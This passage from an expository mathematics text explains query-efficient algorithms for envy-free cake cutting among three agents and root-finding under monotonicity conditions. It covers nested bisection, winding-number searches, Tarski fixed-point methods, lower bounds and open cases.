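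They look for such a point on a second, finer grid. The preference grid, with side r, consists of the divisions that the agents judge. The search grid, with side δ, consists of the points at which the search may evaluate f. Two search points are neighbours if neither of their coordinates differs by more than δ, and we choose δ so small that neither coordinate of f changes by more than 1/8 between neighbours. Since the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 2n/r, δ = r/(16n) is small enough. For three agents, this makes the search grid 48 times as fine as the preference grid. The agents do not have to judge any new divisions, because f at a search point is an average of the counts at at most three preference-grid points.

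For r = 1/1000 the limit is 1/48,000. We round it down to 1/65,536, or 2⁻¹⁶, so that repeated halving always lands on the search grid.

Neighbouring search points never have opposite signs in the same coordinate, because that coordinate would have to change by more than 1/4. Halving a row 16 times gives two neighbours where the sign of f_1 is at most 0 on the left and at least 0 on the right, so at least one of the two signs must be 0.

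The outer bisection also works with signs. In the bottom row, the sign of f_2 is never +1. In the top row, if the sign of f_1 is 0, then f_1 ≤ 1/8, and since f_1 + f_2 ≥ 0, we have f_2 ≥ −1/8, so the sign of f_2 is not −1. After 16 halvings we have two adjacent rows, and the search has found a zero of f_1 in each. The sign of f_2 is at most 0 at the zero in the lower row and at least 0 at the zero in the upper row. If either sign is 0, we have a root.

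### When the zero jumps

In the remaining case, the sign of f_2 is −1 in the lower row and +1 in the upper row. Neighbouring points cannot have opposite signs, so the two zeros of f_1 must be at least two steps apart. This can happen because the sign of f_1 may be 0 along a whole stretch of a row, and bisection returns whichever point of the stretch it tries first. Take δ = 1/8 for illustration, and suppose that f_1 has these signs in two adjacent rows:

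| x_1 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Lower row | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Bisection tries 4/8 first. In the lower row the sign there is 0, so it stops. In the upper row the sign is −1, so it tries 6/8 next and stops there. On a finer grid, a tiny change in f_1 at the first trial point can still move the result by a quarter of the square's width.

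Suppose f_2 has sign −1 at 4/8 in the lower row and +1 at 6/8 in the upper row. The points at 5/8 in both rows are neighbours of each of these points, so the sign of f_2 there can be neither +1 nor −1 and must be 0. Since the sign of f_1 is also 0 there, both points at 5/8 are roots.

The same idea works at any distance because f_1 never decreases as x_1 increases. Let p be the zero found in the lower row and q the one in the upper row, and suppose p < q. Between p and q, the sign of f_1 is 0 or +1 in the lower row and 0 or −1 in the upper row. Let t be the last search point in the lower row, at or before q, where the sign is 0. The lower row then has sign 0 from p to t. If t < q, it has sign +1 from the next point on. Every point of the upper row from t to q is a neighbour of one of these +1 points, so its sign cannot be −1 and must be 0. The sign of f_1 is therefore 0 along the whole path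 that runs from p to t in the lower row, steps up, and continues to q in the upper row. If q < p, the mirror image of this argument applies.

On this path the sign of f_2 starts at −1, ends at +1 and never jumps from one to the other, so it must be 0 somewhere. We find t by bisecting the lower row and then find the root by bisecting the path.

Without monotonicity, the zeros of f_1 could lie on an S-shaped curve that crosses some rows three times. As x_2 increases, the bisection might jump from the first branch of the S to the last. The part joining these branches runs through many other rows, so searching the two adjacent rows may find nothing. When f_1 is monotone in x_1, its zeros in each row form a single stretch, which rules out such a curve. Hollender and colleagues also show that, for two-dimensional functions with no monotonicity, the number of evaluations can grow in proportion to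 the steepness of f.

The argument uses only one of the three monotonicity conditions that the excess function satisfies for three pieces. It doesn't matter how f_1 responds to x_2, or how f_2 responds to either variable.

### Counting the queries

The outer bisection visits about log(1/δ) rows, and each row takes about log(1/δ) evaluations of f. The final search along the path adds only a multiple of log(1/δ). With 1/δ proportional to n/r, this makes O(log²(n/r)) evaluations. Each one takes at most 9n evaluation queries, so the search finds an r-near envy-free division with

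O(n log²(n/r))

queries. To guarantee an envy of at most ε when the agents' values have Lipschitz constant L, we set r = ε/(3L), and the bound becomes O(n log²(nL/ε)).

For three agents and r = 1/1000, the 16 × 16 evaluations of the nested bisection and about 33 more for the path take roughly 8,000 queries, even if we never reuse an answer. For r = 1/1,000,000, each bisection takes 26 steps and the total is about 20,000 queries, whereas checking every point of the preference grid would take nine trillion.

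### Winding numbers

Deng and colleagues had already found a search method for three agents that takes O(log²(L/ε)) queries. It repeatedly cuts a region in two and examines only the boundaries of the parts, rather than following the zeros of one coordinate. Why this works is easiest to see with the function f.

As a point moves once anticlockwise round the boundary of a region, the vector f at that point traces a closed curve in the plane. If this curve passes through the origin, f is zero at some point on the boundary. Otherwise, the curve's winding number is the number of times it goes anticlockwise round the origin minus the number of times it goes clockwise.

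If the winding number is not zero, the region contains a zero of f. If we gradually shrink the boundary to a single point inside the region, the curve that f traces also shrinks to a point, and its winding number ends at 0. A winding number is a whole number, so it can change only if the curve passes through the origin, which means that f = 0 somewhere in the region.

When we cut a region in two, the winding numbers of the two parts add up to that of the whole, because going round both parts covers the cut once in each direction and these contributions cancel. So if the whole region has a non-zero winding number, at least one part does too, and we can keep that part and cut again.

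In the running example, as we go round the whole square, f goes once anticlockwise round the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so the winding number is 1. We first cut the square at x_1 = 0.5. Throughout the right half, f_1 is at least 1, so the curve for that half stays to the right of the origin and cannot go round it. We therefore keep the left half. Further cuts at x_2 = 0.5, x_1 = 0.25 and x_2 = 0.75 leave a single cell. At its corners, in anticlockwise order, f is (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2), and the quadrilateral with these values as corners contains the origin.

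### The search of Deng, Qi and Saberi

Deng and colleagues apply this idea to the triangle of piece lengths, with the owners' labels from the Simmons–Su procedure in place of the vectors f. If we treat the labels 1, 2 and 3 as the corners of a small triangle, going round the boundary of a region produces a walk from corner to corner. We can count how often the walk goes round the small triangle by using just one of its sides, adding 1 for every step from label 1 to label 2 and subtracting 1 for every step from 2 to 1. Deng and colleagues call the total the index of the region. In terms of Su's house, the index counts the outside doors, each with a plus or minus sign. A single cell has index 1 or −1 if it has all three labels, and 0 otherwise. A region with a non-zero index therefore contains a cell with three different labels, which gives each agent a piece she chose.

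Monotonicity also makes it unnecessary to ask for every label on a long boundary, which would take too many questions. While the first piece keeps its length and the second cut moves from left to right, an agent's choice changes at most twice. Binary search finds each change in about log N questions, where the grid has N steps along each side. Between changes, each agent's answer stays the same and the three owners take turns, so the labels repeat with period three. The index can then be computed by arithmetic alone.

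The same is true along lines on which the last piece has a fixed length. It fails in the third direction, where the middle piece slides along the cake without changing length, because an agent may want that piece at two positions but not at one between them. The algorithm therefore cuts only along lines of the first two kinds. Its regions have at most five sides, and the only side in the third direction is where the middle piece is empty, which causes no trouble.

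Each round halves the region in its longer direction and keeps a half with a non-zero index. A round needs at most 30 binary searches, because each of the three agents changes their choice at most twice along each of five sides. After about 2 log N rounds, at most two cells remain, and one of them has all three labels. The total is at most about 60 log² N questions about favourite pieces, or 6,000 for N = 1,024.

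If preferences are not monotone, the algorithm can still query every point on each cut. The cuts get shorter, so the total number of queries is proportional to N, the length of the first cut, rather than to N², the number of cells in the grid. For general preferences, no algorithm improves on this rate of growth.

### Strips of the preference grid

Igarashi and Meunier combine counts of all the agents' choices with a search over strips. Their strips are vertical because they draw x_2 on the horizontal axis, but in the coordinates used here the strips are horizontal. Their search visits only rows of the preference grid and directly uses the fact that the counts are interpolated.

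In each row, demand for piece 1 rises from 0 to its maximum as x_1 increases. Binary search finds the two neighbouring grid points between which this demand passes its target, and interpolation gives the exact crossing point and the demand for piece 2 there. So that each row has only one crossing, Igarashi and Meunier lower the target for piece 1 slightly. The count at a grid point is a whole number and can't equal the lowered target, so demand can't stay level at the target. The shift is small enough that any triangle that solves the shifted problem also solves the original one.

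A bisection over the rows then leaves a strip of height r. Demand for piece 2 is too low at the crossing on one side of the strip and too high at the crossing on the other. These two crossings may be in cells that are far apart. At any grid column between them, demand for piece 1 is above its target on one side of the strip and below it on the other, so it crosses the target exactly once on the short edge between the two sides. These edges serve as the path of zeros. Bisecting over them leads to a cell where demand for piece 2 is too low at one crossing on the boundary and too high at another. Inside the cell, the points with the right demand for piece 1 connect these two crossings, and at some point between them the demand for piece 2 is also right.

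In the running example, the strip lies between x_2 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.75. With the slightly lower target, the crossings are just left of x_1 = 0.25 in the lower row and just left of x_1 = 0.375 in the upper row, so they are in different cells. The edge between these cells, at x_1 = 0.25, also has a crossing, close to the lower row. Hardly anyone wants piece 2 there, so the change from too little to too much demand happens in the cell to the right, the same cell the other searches found.

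With 1/r = ⌈6L/ε⌉, the algorithm runs in time O(n log²(L/ε)) and gives an ε-envy-free division among three groups of any prescribed sizes. It also works with a birthday agent. Unlike the bound for nested bisection, this bound does not have the number of agents, n, inside the logarithm, because Igarashi and Meunier know that f is linear on each triangle and can compute its crossings exactly. Hollender and colleagues treat f as an unknown function whose steepness grows with n, so they need a finer search grid when there are more agents.

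They point out that Deligkas, Filos-Ratsikas and Hollender had already used partial monotonicity in a similar binary search for two equal shares, where only one of the two agents needs monotone preferences.

### A cake with two layers

Nested bisection needs so little monotonicity that it also works for a problem in which most of the usual monotonicity fails. *Cake cutting under conflicting constraints* (Igarashi, 2022) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who want to use a seminar room and an exercise room between nine and five. If we divide each room's day separately, Alice may get both rooms for the same hour, although she can be in only one. The two rooms are the layers of a cake. Each agent should get at most one interval in each layer, and each agent's intervals must not overlap in time.

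For two agents, cut and choose still works. Alice picks a time t and forms two bundles: the seminar room before t with the exercise room after t, and the exercise room before t with the seminar room after t. As t moves from the start of the day to the end, the bundles swap contents, so at some t she values them equally. Bob then chooses a bundle. Hadi Hosseini, Igarashi and Andrew Searns, who introduced the problem in 2020, left open whether three agents can always divide two layers without envy.

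Igarashi and Meunier show that three agents with monotone preferences can, with a short knife at x_1 for the top layer and a long knife at x_2 for both. The bundles are:

| Bundle | Top layer | Bottom layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | before x_1 | nothing |
| 2 | from x_1 to x_2, if x_1 < x_2 | after x_2 |
| 3 | after both knives | before x_2 |

No bundle contains both layers at the same time. When the long knife moves right, bundle 2 may gain time in the top layer but loses time in the bottom one, and bundle 3 does the opposite, so we cannot predict how demand will change. When the short knife moves right, only bundle 1 grows. Demand for bundle 1 therefore never falls as x_1 increases, and this is the only monotonicity the search uses.

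The boundary conditions need new arguments. Let the top layer be the one that at least half of the agents prefer as a whole. If the short knife is at the far right, bundle 1 is the whole top layer and the other two bundles share the bottom layer. At least half of the agents then want bundle 1, more than the required third. If the short knife is at the far left, bundle 1 is empty and nobody wants it. So every row has a crossing.

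The bottom row, with the long knife at the start of the day, and the top row, with it at the end, contain the same divisions with bundles 2 and 3 swapped. If demand for bundle 2 is too low at the crossing in one of these rows, it is too high at the crossing in the other, so the bisection over rows can begin. This symmetry helps only if bundles 2 and 3 have the same target. The result for two layers therefore covers three groups whose sizes differ by at most one, whereas with one layer the sizes can be arbitrary. The time is again O(n log²(L/ε)).

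With more layers, Igarashi and Meunier prove that an envy-free division with long knives exists if the number of groups is a prime power and is at least the number of layers. Their proof uses Volovikov's theorem and gives no algorithm.

### Additive values: one logarithm instead of two

If values are additive and the algorithm may ask cut queries, three agents need only O(log(1/ε)) queries. Brânzei and Nisan get this bound by simulating a moving-knife procedure that Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams published in 2004. In such a procedure, knives move across the cake until an agent calls out.

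Each agent marks the point where the left part of the cake is worth 1/3 to them. Let A's mark be the leftmost. We cut there, and A divides the rest into two parts that she values equally, so all three pieces are worth 1/3 to her. B and C each value the left piece at no more than 1/3, so each has a favourite among the middle and right pieces. If they can take different favourites, A takes the left piece and nobody envies anyone.

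If B and C both prefer the right piece, a sword at the second cut moves to the right. A keeps adjusting the first cut so that the left and middle pieces stay equally valuable to her. The right piece shrinks, and eventually B or C likes one of the other pieces just as much. That agent takes it, the other takes the right piece, and A takes the remaining piece, which is one of her two equal favourites. If B and C both prefer the middle piece, the two cuts move towards each other while A keeps the outer pieces equally valuable to her.

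A discrete algorithm tests individual sword positions instead of moving the sword continuously, and each test takes a constant number of queries. A values the cake to the left of the sword and marks the point that halves that value, and B and C then value the three pieces. The algorithm keeps an interval of sword positions. At one end B and C both want the shrinking piece, and at the other end at least one of them doesn't. The algorithm shortens this interval until it is worth very little to every agent. Cut queries can halve an interval according to an agent's own values, so the algorithm needs no Lipschitz constant. Brânzei and Nisan assume that the values have densities, and Mackenzie and Suzuki extend the bound to all additive values.

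This search saves a factor of log(1/ε) because A can restore the tie between two pieces with a single cut query, whereas nested bisection must search for a zero of f_1 in every row. When the densities have a known upper bound, Brânzei and Nisan show that O(log(1/ε)) evaluation queries can simulate a cut query with an error of at most ε. Without cut queries, this search therefore needs about log²(1/ε) queries, as nested bisection does.

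A moving-knife procedure can be simulated without finding the exact division at which it would stop. Stromquist's procedure from 1980 also uses a sword that moves from left to right. Each agent holds a knife over the point that halves, in their view, the cake to the right of the sword, and the middle knife marks a possible second cut. The first agent to think that the left piece is at least as good as either of the other two calls out and receives it. Deng and colleagues construct an agent who stays within a tiny amount η of calling out while the sword moves a long way. Changing her values by η/2 on either side of any one point makes her call out there, and an evaluation query can detect this change only if one of its endpoints is within η of that point. So polylog(1/η) evaluation queries are not enough to find where the sword stops. Brânzei and Nisan can still simulate the procedure with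 O(log(1/ε)) queries when the densities lie between two positive constants, because they accept any division with little envy.

They also prove that no algorithm for three agents can improve on log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor. Their proof adapts Stromquist's rigid agents, replacing each of the two points where the cuts have to be by a short interval:

| Agent | [0, 0.34] | [0.34, 0.35] | [0.35, 0.67] | [0.67, 0.68] | [0.68, 1] |
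|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Let k be the value that all three agents give each short interval. As long as the algorithm has no marks inside these intervals, every division along its existing marks leaves somebody with envy of at least k/100. An adversary can answer each cut query so that both intervals still contain unmarked intervals 1/100 as long, and the values around them follow the same pattern. Each query therefore reduces k by a factor of at most 100. Since k starts at 0.01, the envy after q queries is at least 100^−(q+2), and the algorithm needs at least log(1/ε)/log(100) − 2 queries. For ε = 10⁻¹² that is only four, but the number grows without limit as ε shrinks. The bound grows at the same rate even if the algorithm may evaluate any interval and place the final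 cuts anywhere.

These rigid agents also have monotone preferences and a Lipschitz constant below √2, so the lower bound applies to the more general problem too. The searches for monotone preferences use on the order of log²(1/ε) queries, one logarithmic factor more than the lower bound.

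## Root-finding with more pieces: which monotonicity conditions help

For three pieces, nested bisection uses only one of the monotonicity conditions that the excess function satisfies. With four pieces, the function has three variables and satisfies five of the nine possible conditions, which raises the question of whether a third layer of bisection would be enough. To find out how much such conditions help, Hollender and colleagues study functions in general. Let f be a function from a d-dimensional cube to d-dimensional space, with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose an algorithm can access f only by evaluating it at points of its choice. They ask how many evaluations the algorithm needs to find an ε-root if f satisfies some of the d² monotonicity conditions.

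### Without monotonicity

Hollender and colleagues require f to be positive-switching, which means that each f_i is at most 0 where x_i is lowest and at least 0 where x_i is highest. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem then guarantees a root. The theorem holds on any box, not just a cube, and *On the number of limit cycles for piecewise polynomial holomorphic systems* (2023) states it this way, with separate limits for each coordinate. A search can therefore continue inside a smaller box as long as the boundary condition still holds there.

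A crude search evaluates f on a grid with spacing ε/L. Some cell contains a root, and f changes by at most ε within a cell, so every corner of that cell is an ε-root. The search takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations.

No algorithm can do much better in general, because root-finding is at least as hard as finding a fixed point. Suppose h maps the cube [0,1]^d into itself, and let f(x) = x − h(x), as in the derivation of Brouwer's theorem from Miranda's. When x_i = 0, we have f_i(x) = −h_i(x) ≤ 0, and when x_i = 1, we have f_i(x) = 1 − h_i(x) ≥ 0. So f is positive-switching, and its ε-roots are exactly the points that h moves by at most ε in each coordinate. The Lipschitz constant of f exceeds that of h by at most 1. Any algorithm that finds ε-roots therefore finds approximate fixed points, and every lower bound for finding approximate fixed points applies to it.

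Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved such a bound in 1989 by hiding a path in the cube. As *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) explains, a function of this kind moves every point by at least a constant distance, except near the end of the path. Their bound for two variables is of order L/ε. Chen and Deng extended it in 2005 to

(L/ε)^(d−1)

for d variables, and this is also the right order. In a discrete version of the fixed-point problem, on a grid with n points in each direction, *Paths Beyond Local Search* cites an upper bound of 7n^(d−1) queries. For three variables and L/ε = 1,000, the crude search takes about a billion evaluations and the best possible algorithm takes on the order of a million. Bisection in one variable takes ten.

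### Two variables: any one condition is enough

If f_1 never decreases when x_1 increases, nested bisection already solves the diagonal case with O(log²(L/ε)) evaluations. By symmetry, the same is true if f_2 never decreases when x_2 increases.

Suppose instead that f_1 never increases when x_2 increases. We again use signs on a fine grid with threshold ε, but we search by columns. Within a column, x_1 is fixed, so f_1 never increases on the way up. If f_1 changes sign, bisection finds a point where its sign is 0, and we mark that point. If f_1 is negative throughout the column, we mark the bottom, and if it is positive throughout, we mark the top.

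We can assume strict boundary conditions, since adding a layer of grid points around the square makes them strict. Then f_1 is negative everywhere in the leftmost column, so the mark is at the bottom, where f_2 is negative. In the rightmost column, the mark is at the top, where f_2 is positive. Bisecting over the columns finds two adjacent columns with f_2 at most 0 at the left mark and at least 0 at the right mark.

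If f_1 has sign 0 at both marks, the path argument from the search over rows works with the axes exchanged. Otherwise, f_1 is either negative throughout the left column or positive throughout the right column. These cases are mirror images, so suppose f_1 is negative throughout the left column, which puts the left mark at the bottom. Since neighbours never have opposite signs, f_1 is not positive anywhere in the right column. It is also not negative below the right mark, because its sign at the mark is 0 and it can only fall on the way up. So f_1 has sign 0 from the bottom of the right column to the mark. On this stretch, f_2 is negative at the bottom and 0 or above at the mark, so one more bisection finds a root.

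The direction of an ex-diagonal condition does not matter here. If f_1 increases with x_2, we replace x_2 by 1 − x_2 and f_2 by −f_2. The new function is still positive-switching, and its first coordinate decreases with the new variable.

### Three variables: seven conditions out of nine are not enough

The three-variable case is different. Hollender and colleagues embed an arbitrary two-dimensional problem in a three-dimensional function that satisfies all but two of the nine conditions.

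Let g = (g_1, g_2) be any positive-switching function on the square [−1,1]² with Lipschitz constant 1. Write T(t) for the number t cut off at −1 and 1, so that T(3) = 1 and T(0.4) = 0.4. On the cube [−1,1]³, define

f_1(x) = g_1(x_1, x_3) + 2(x_1 − T(2x_2 − x_3)),

f_2(x) = 2x_2 − x_1 − x_3,

f_3(x) = g_2(x_1, x_3) + 2(x_3 − T(2x_2 − x_1)).

On the plane where x_2 is the average of x_1 and x_3, we have 2x_2 − x_3 = x_1 and 2x_2 − x_1 = x_3. The extra terms vanish, so f_1 = g_1, f_2 = 0 and f_3 = g_2. The plane is a tilted copy of the square, and on it f is just g. Monotonicity conditions restrict only movements parallel to an axis, and any movement within this plane changes at least two coordinates, so f can satisfy many of these conditions even though g satisfies none.

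We can check the required properties one at a time.

The function is positive-switching. Where x_1 = −1, g_1 is at most 0, and so is −1 − T(2x_2 − x_3), because T is never below −1. Where x_1 = 1, both terms are at least 0. The same argument works for f_3. For f_2, the sum x_1 + x_3 lies between −2 and 2, while 2x_2 is −2 where x_2 = −1 and 2 where x_2 = 1.

All three diagonal conditions hold. When x_1 rises by t, the term 2x_1 rises by 2t and g_1 falls by at most t, so f_1 rises. The same argument shows that f_3 rises with x_3, and f_2 clearly rises with x_2.

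Four of the six ex-diagonal conditions hold, since f_2 falls when x_1 or x_3 rises, and f_1 and f_3 never rise when x_2 rises. The other two, on how f_1 depends on x_3 and how f_3 depends on x_1, fail. For example, on the line x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1, 2x_2 − x_3 is at least 1, so T cuts it off at 1 and f_1 = g_1(0, x_3) − 2, which rises and falls with g_1.

Finally, an ε-root of f gives a 3ε-root of g. If f_2 is within ε of 0, then 2x_2 − x_3 is within ε of x_1, and it stays within ε after the cut-off because x_1 lies in [−1,1]. The extra term in f_1 is then at most 2ε in absolute value. Since |f_1| ≤ ε, it follows that |g_1(x_1, x_3)| ≤ 3ε. The same bound holds for g_2.

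Each evaluation of f takes one evaluation of g, and the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 9. Some functions g require on the order of 1/ε evaluations, so the corresponding f does too, and multiplying f by a constant turns this into a lower bound of order L/ε. For more than three variables, Hollender and colleagues add coordinates that are zero everywhere, which trivially satisfy every condition. So even with d² − 2 monotonicity conditions, the number of evaluations can grow tenfold with each further decimal digit of accuracy.

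### All ex-diagonal conditions: Tarski's theorem

A fast search is possible if every f_i never increases when another variable x_j increases. No diagonal condition is necessary.

We again use signs on a grid, now with spacing δ = ε/L, and write s(x) for the vector of signs at x. Let

h(x) = x − δ · s(x).

This map moves each coordinate down one grid step where f_i is too large and up one step where it is too small. The boundary condition keeps h(x) inside the cube. A fixed point of h is a point where every sign is 0, which is an ε-root.

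The map also preserves order, meaning that if x′ is at least as large as x in every coordinate, then h(x′) is at least as large as h(x) in every coordinate. It is enough to check this when a single coordinate x_j rises by one step. For every other coordinate i, the sign s_i cannot rise, so h_i cannot fall. The sign s_j can rise by at most 1, because neighbours never have opposite signs. This lowers h_j by at most δ, while the step in x_j raises it by δ, so h_j cannot fall either.

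Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that every order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and the grid is one. For a grid, we can prove this simply by applying h repeatedly, starting at the lowest corner. The first step cannot go down, and because h preserves order, no later step can either. Each step that changes anything raises some coordinate by at least δ, so the process reaches a fixed point after at most d/δ steps.

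That climb is slow, but order also allows a search by halving, which Dang, Qi and Ye developed. Set x_d to the middle of its range and hold it there. The first d − 1 coordinates of f, as functions of the other variables, are still positive-switching and still satisfy all the ex-diagonal conditions, so the same algorithm, one dimension lower, finds a point y where their signs are all 0. Then look at f_d(y):

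- If its sign is 0, y is a root.
- If it is negative, keep only the points x with x_i ≥ y_i for every i.
- If it is positive, keep only the points x with x_i ≤ y_i for every i.

Suppose f_d(y) is negative. On each new lower side x_j = y_j of the new box, every other coordinate is at least as large as at y. By the ex-diagonal conditions, the sign of f_j there is no higher than at y, where it is at most 0. The new box therefore satisfies the boundary condition and contains a root. Each round halves the box in the last direction, so the algorithm for d variables calls the algorithm for d − 1 variables about log(1/δ) times, which gives O(log^d(L/ε)) evaluations in total for fixed d.

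Let f_1 = x_1 − x_2/2 − 1/4 and f_2 = x_2 − x_1/2 − 7/16 on the unit square. At x_2 = 1/2, the root of f_1 is x_1 = 1/2, where f_2 is −3/16, so we keep the upper right quarter of the square. At x_2 = 3/4, the root of f_1 is x_1 = 5/8, where f_2 is 0, so the search ends. Nested bisection would also have moved to a higher row after the first round, but it could not have ruled out the values of x_1 below 1/2.

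### Faster algorithms and their limits

Any faster algorithm for finding Tarski fixed points also speeds up this root-finding method. Hollender and colleagues used a 2022 algorithm by Chen and Li, which lowers the exponent of the logarithm from d to ⌈(d + 1)/2⌉. For three variables, this gives O(log²(L/ε)) evaluations.

The improvement comes from dropping the requirement that the halving step find a point of the middle slice where the first d − 1 signs are 0. Any point of the slice where no coordinate of f is positive is enough, because we can keep the box above it, and so is any point where no coordinate is negative. *The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, March 2026) showed how to find such a point in a three-dimensional slice with O(log n) queries, where n is the number of grid points in each direction. Four variables therefore need only O(log² n) queries, the same bound as for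 two or three.

In October, *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the exponent of log n to about log d. Its algorithm solves a k-dimensional slice by making about k · 2^k · log n calls to a problem with fewer than k/2 dimensions. Each factor of log n therefore removes at least half of the dimensions, whereas plain halving removes only one.

The table gives the exponent of log n in each bound, for a fixed number of variables.

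| Variables | Plain halving | 2022 | March 2026 | October 2026 | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The lower bound of log² n already holds for two variables. Its proof, by Etessami and colleagues, uses functions that *The Quantum Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2026) describes as herringbones. In each one, a path called the spine climbs from the lowest corner of the grid to the highest. The function moves points off the spine diagonally towards it, and points on the spine towards the fixed point. The natural algorithm runs a binary search along the spine, and finding each point of the spine takes another binary search across it.

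Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, repeat this kind of nesting. They start with a binary search and hide the answer to each comparison at the fixed point of a smaller Tarski problem. The algorithm must solve the smaller problem to learn the answer, so the query counts multiply. Each repetition turns d variables into 4d + 1 and adds a factor of log n, so no single power of log n is enough for every d. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, needs only 3d variables for each extra factor. The entries for 6, 10 and 18 variables in the last column come from Zólomy's bound, which is for deterministic algorithms.

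These results count only queries, not the computation between them. The query bounds no longer apply if the number of variables may grow and the algorithm can inspect a circuit that computes the function. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, show that the problem stays hard in this setting if any of several standard assumptions in cryptography holds. ChatGPT 6-Astra found the first version of their reduction, which was very complex, and they then simplified it.

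Further assumptions about the function can make the search faster. A contraction brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. *Monotone Contractions* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find an approximate fixed point with O(log(1/ε)) queries when a function in three dimensions is a contraction and also preserves order.

### If one boundary condition is missing

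In one dimension, a monotone function that has a root must change sign or touch zero, so bisection works without a separate boundary condition. Hollender and colleagues show that this fails in two dimensions, even if all four monotonicity conditions hold and we know that a root exists.

Let g be a function of one variable on [−1,1] that has a root and has Lipschitz constant 1. Define

f_1(x) = g(x_1) + 2(x_1 − x_2),

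f_2(x) = x_2 − x_1.

When x_1 rises by t, g falls by at most t, so f_1 rises. The other three conditions follow directly from the formulas, and f_2 is positive-switching. But f_1 may not be positive-switching, because at the corner (−1, −1) it equals g(−1), which may be positive. If g(p) = 0, then (p, p) is a root of f. Conversely, at an ε-root of f the coordinates differ by at most ε, so x_1 is a 3ε-root of g.

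Finding that 3ε-root can be slow. Suppose g(x) = min(4ε, |x − p|), which is 4ε except in a narrow dip around an unknown point p. A query that returns 4ε shows only that p is at least 4ε away, which rules out a stretch of length at most 8ε. The interval has length 2, so an algorithm may need about 1/(4ε) queries.

### What remains open

The table collects the results for positive-switching functions. Unless it says otherwise, the diagonal conditions are increasing and the ex-diagonal ones decreasing.

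| Variables | Monotonicity conditions that hold | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | order of log(L/ε) |
| 2 | none | order of L/ε |
| 2 | any one | at most order of log²(L/ε) |
| 3 or more | all except f_1 in x_3 and f_3 in x_1 | at least order of L/ε |
| 3 or more | all ex-diagonal | at most a fixed power of log(L/ε) |
| 3 or more | all ex-diagonal but one | left open |
| 3 or more | all ex-diagonal, but increasing | left open |

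The newer Tarski algorithms do not settle either of the two open cases, because the map h no longer preserves order. For two variables, we reversed the conditions by replacing x_j with 1 − x_j and f_j with −f_j, but this cannot work in the increasing case with three variables. Of the conditions on f_1 in x_2, on f_2 in x_3 and on f_3 in x_1, the replacement for each j reverses exactly two, so three increasing conditions can never become three decreasing ones.

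The hard three-dimensional function is almost an example of the increasing case. Where T cuts nothing off, f_1 rises with x_3 and f_3 rises with x_1. If we replace x_2 by −x_2 and f_2 by −f_2, all six ex-diagonal conditions are increasing there. Elsewhere the cut-off makes two of them fail, but without it the function would not be positive-switching.

### Why the cake function does not qualify

To apply the Tarski search to four pieces, we would need demand for each piece never to rise when the variable of any other piece increases. The excess function does not have this property. Suppose an agent values every interval at its length, and the first two cuts are at 0.4 and 0.45. As the third cut x_3 moves right, her choice changes like this:

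| x_3 | Lengths of pieces 1 to 4 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.15, 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.25, 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.4, 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.45, 0.1 | 3 |

She chooses piece 1 only while x_3 is between 0.6 and 0.85, so her contribution to f_1 rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0. Piece 1 never changes, but she switches to it from piece 4 as piece 4 shrinks, and then switches to piece 3 as piece 3 grows. The same can happen with any piece that does not touch the moving cut, as it did with piece 1 in the three-piece case.

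Hollender and colleagues suggest studying functions that rise up to some point and then fall. A single agent's demand for an unchanged piece has this shape, but total demand need not. Suppose a second agent has value 0.4 spread evenly over [0, 0.4] and value 0.6 spread evenly over [0.45, 0.55]. She chooses piece 1 only when x_3 is between about 0.483 and 0.517. The two agents' total demand for piece 1 rises to 1 and falls to 0 twice.

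The conditions the cake function does satisfy are not enough by themselves to make root-finding easy. For four pieces, alternating monotonicity means the three diagonal conditions, together with f_2 decreasing in x_1 and f_3 decreasing in x_2. The hard three-dimensional function satisfies all five, since monotonicity fails only for f_1 in x_3 and f_3 in x_1.

The one remaining difference is that the hard function is positive-switching while the cake function is sum-switching, and rescaling removes it. We can assume that g_2 is at least some constant c > 0 where x_3 = 1, because we can surround the square with a border on which g points outwards without adding roots. We then multiply f_2 by 3 and f_3 by a large constant M, which changes neither the exact roots nor the monotonicity conditions.

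Where x_2 = 1, the cut-off gives T(2 − x_3) = 1, so f_1 = g_1 − 2(1 − x_1). Since g_1 is at least 0 at x_1 = 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1, f_1 is at least −3(1 − x_1). Also, 3f_2 = 3(2 − x_1 − x_3) is at least 3(1 − x_1), so f_1 + 3f_2 ≥ 0. Where x_3 = 1, f_1 + 3f_2 is at least −18 and f_3 is at least c, so M = 18/c makes the sum of the three coordinates, f_1 + 3f_2 + Mf_3, at least 0. The other parts of sum-switching follow directly from positive-switching.

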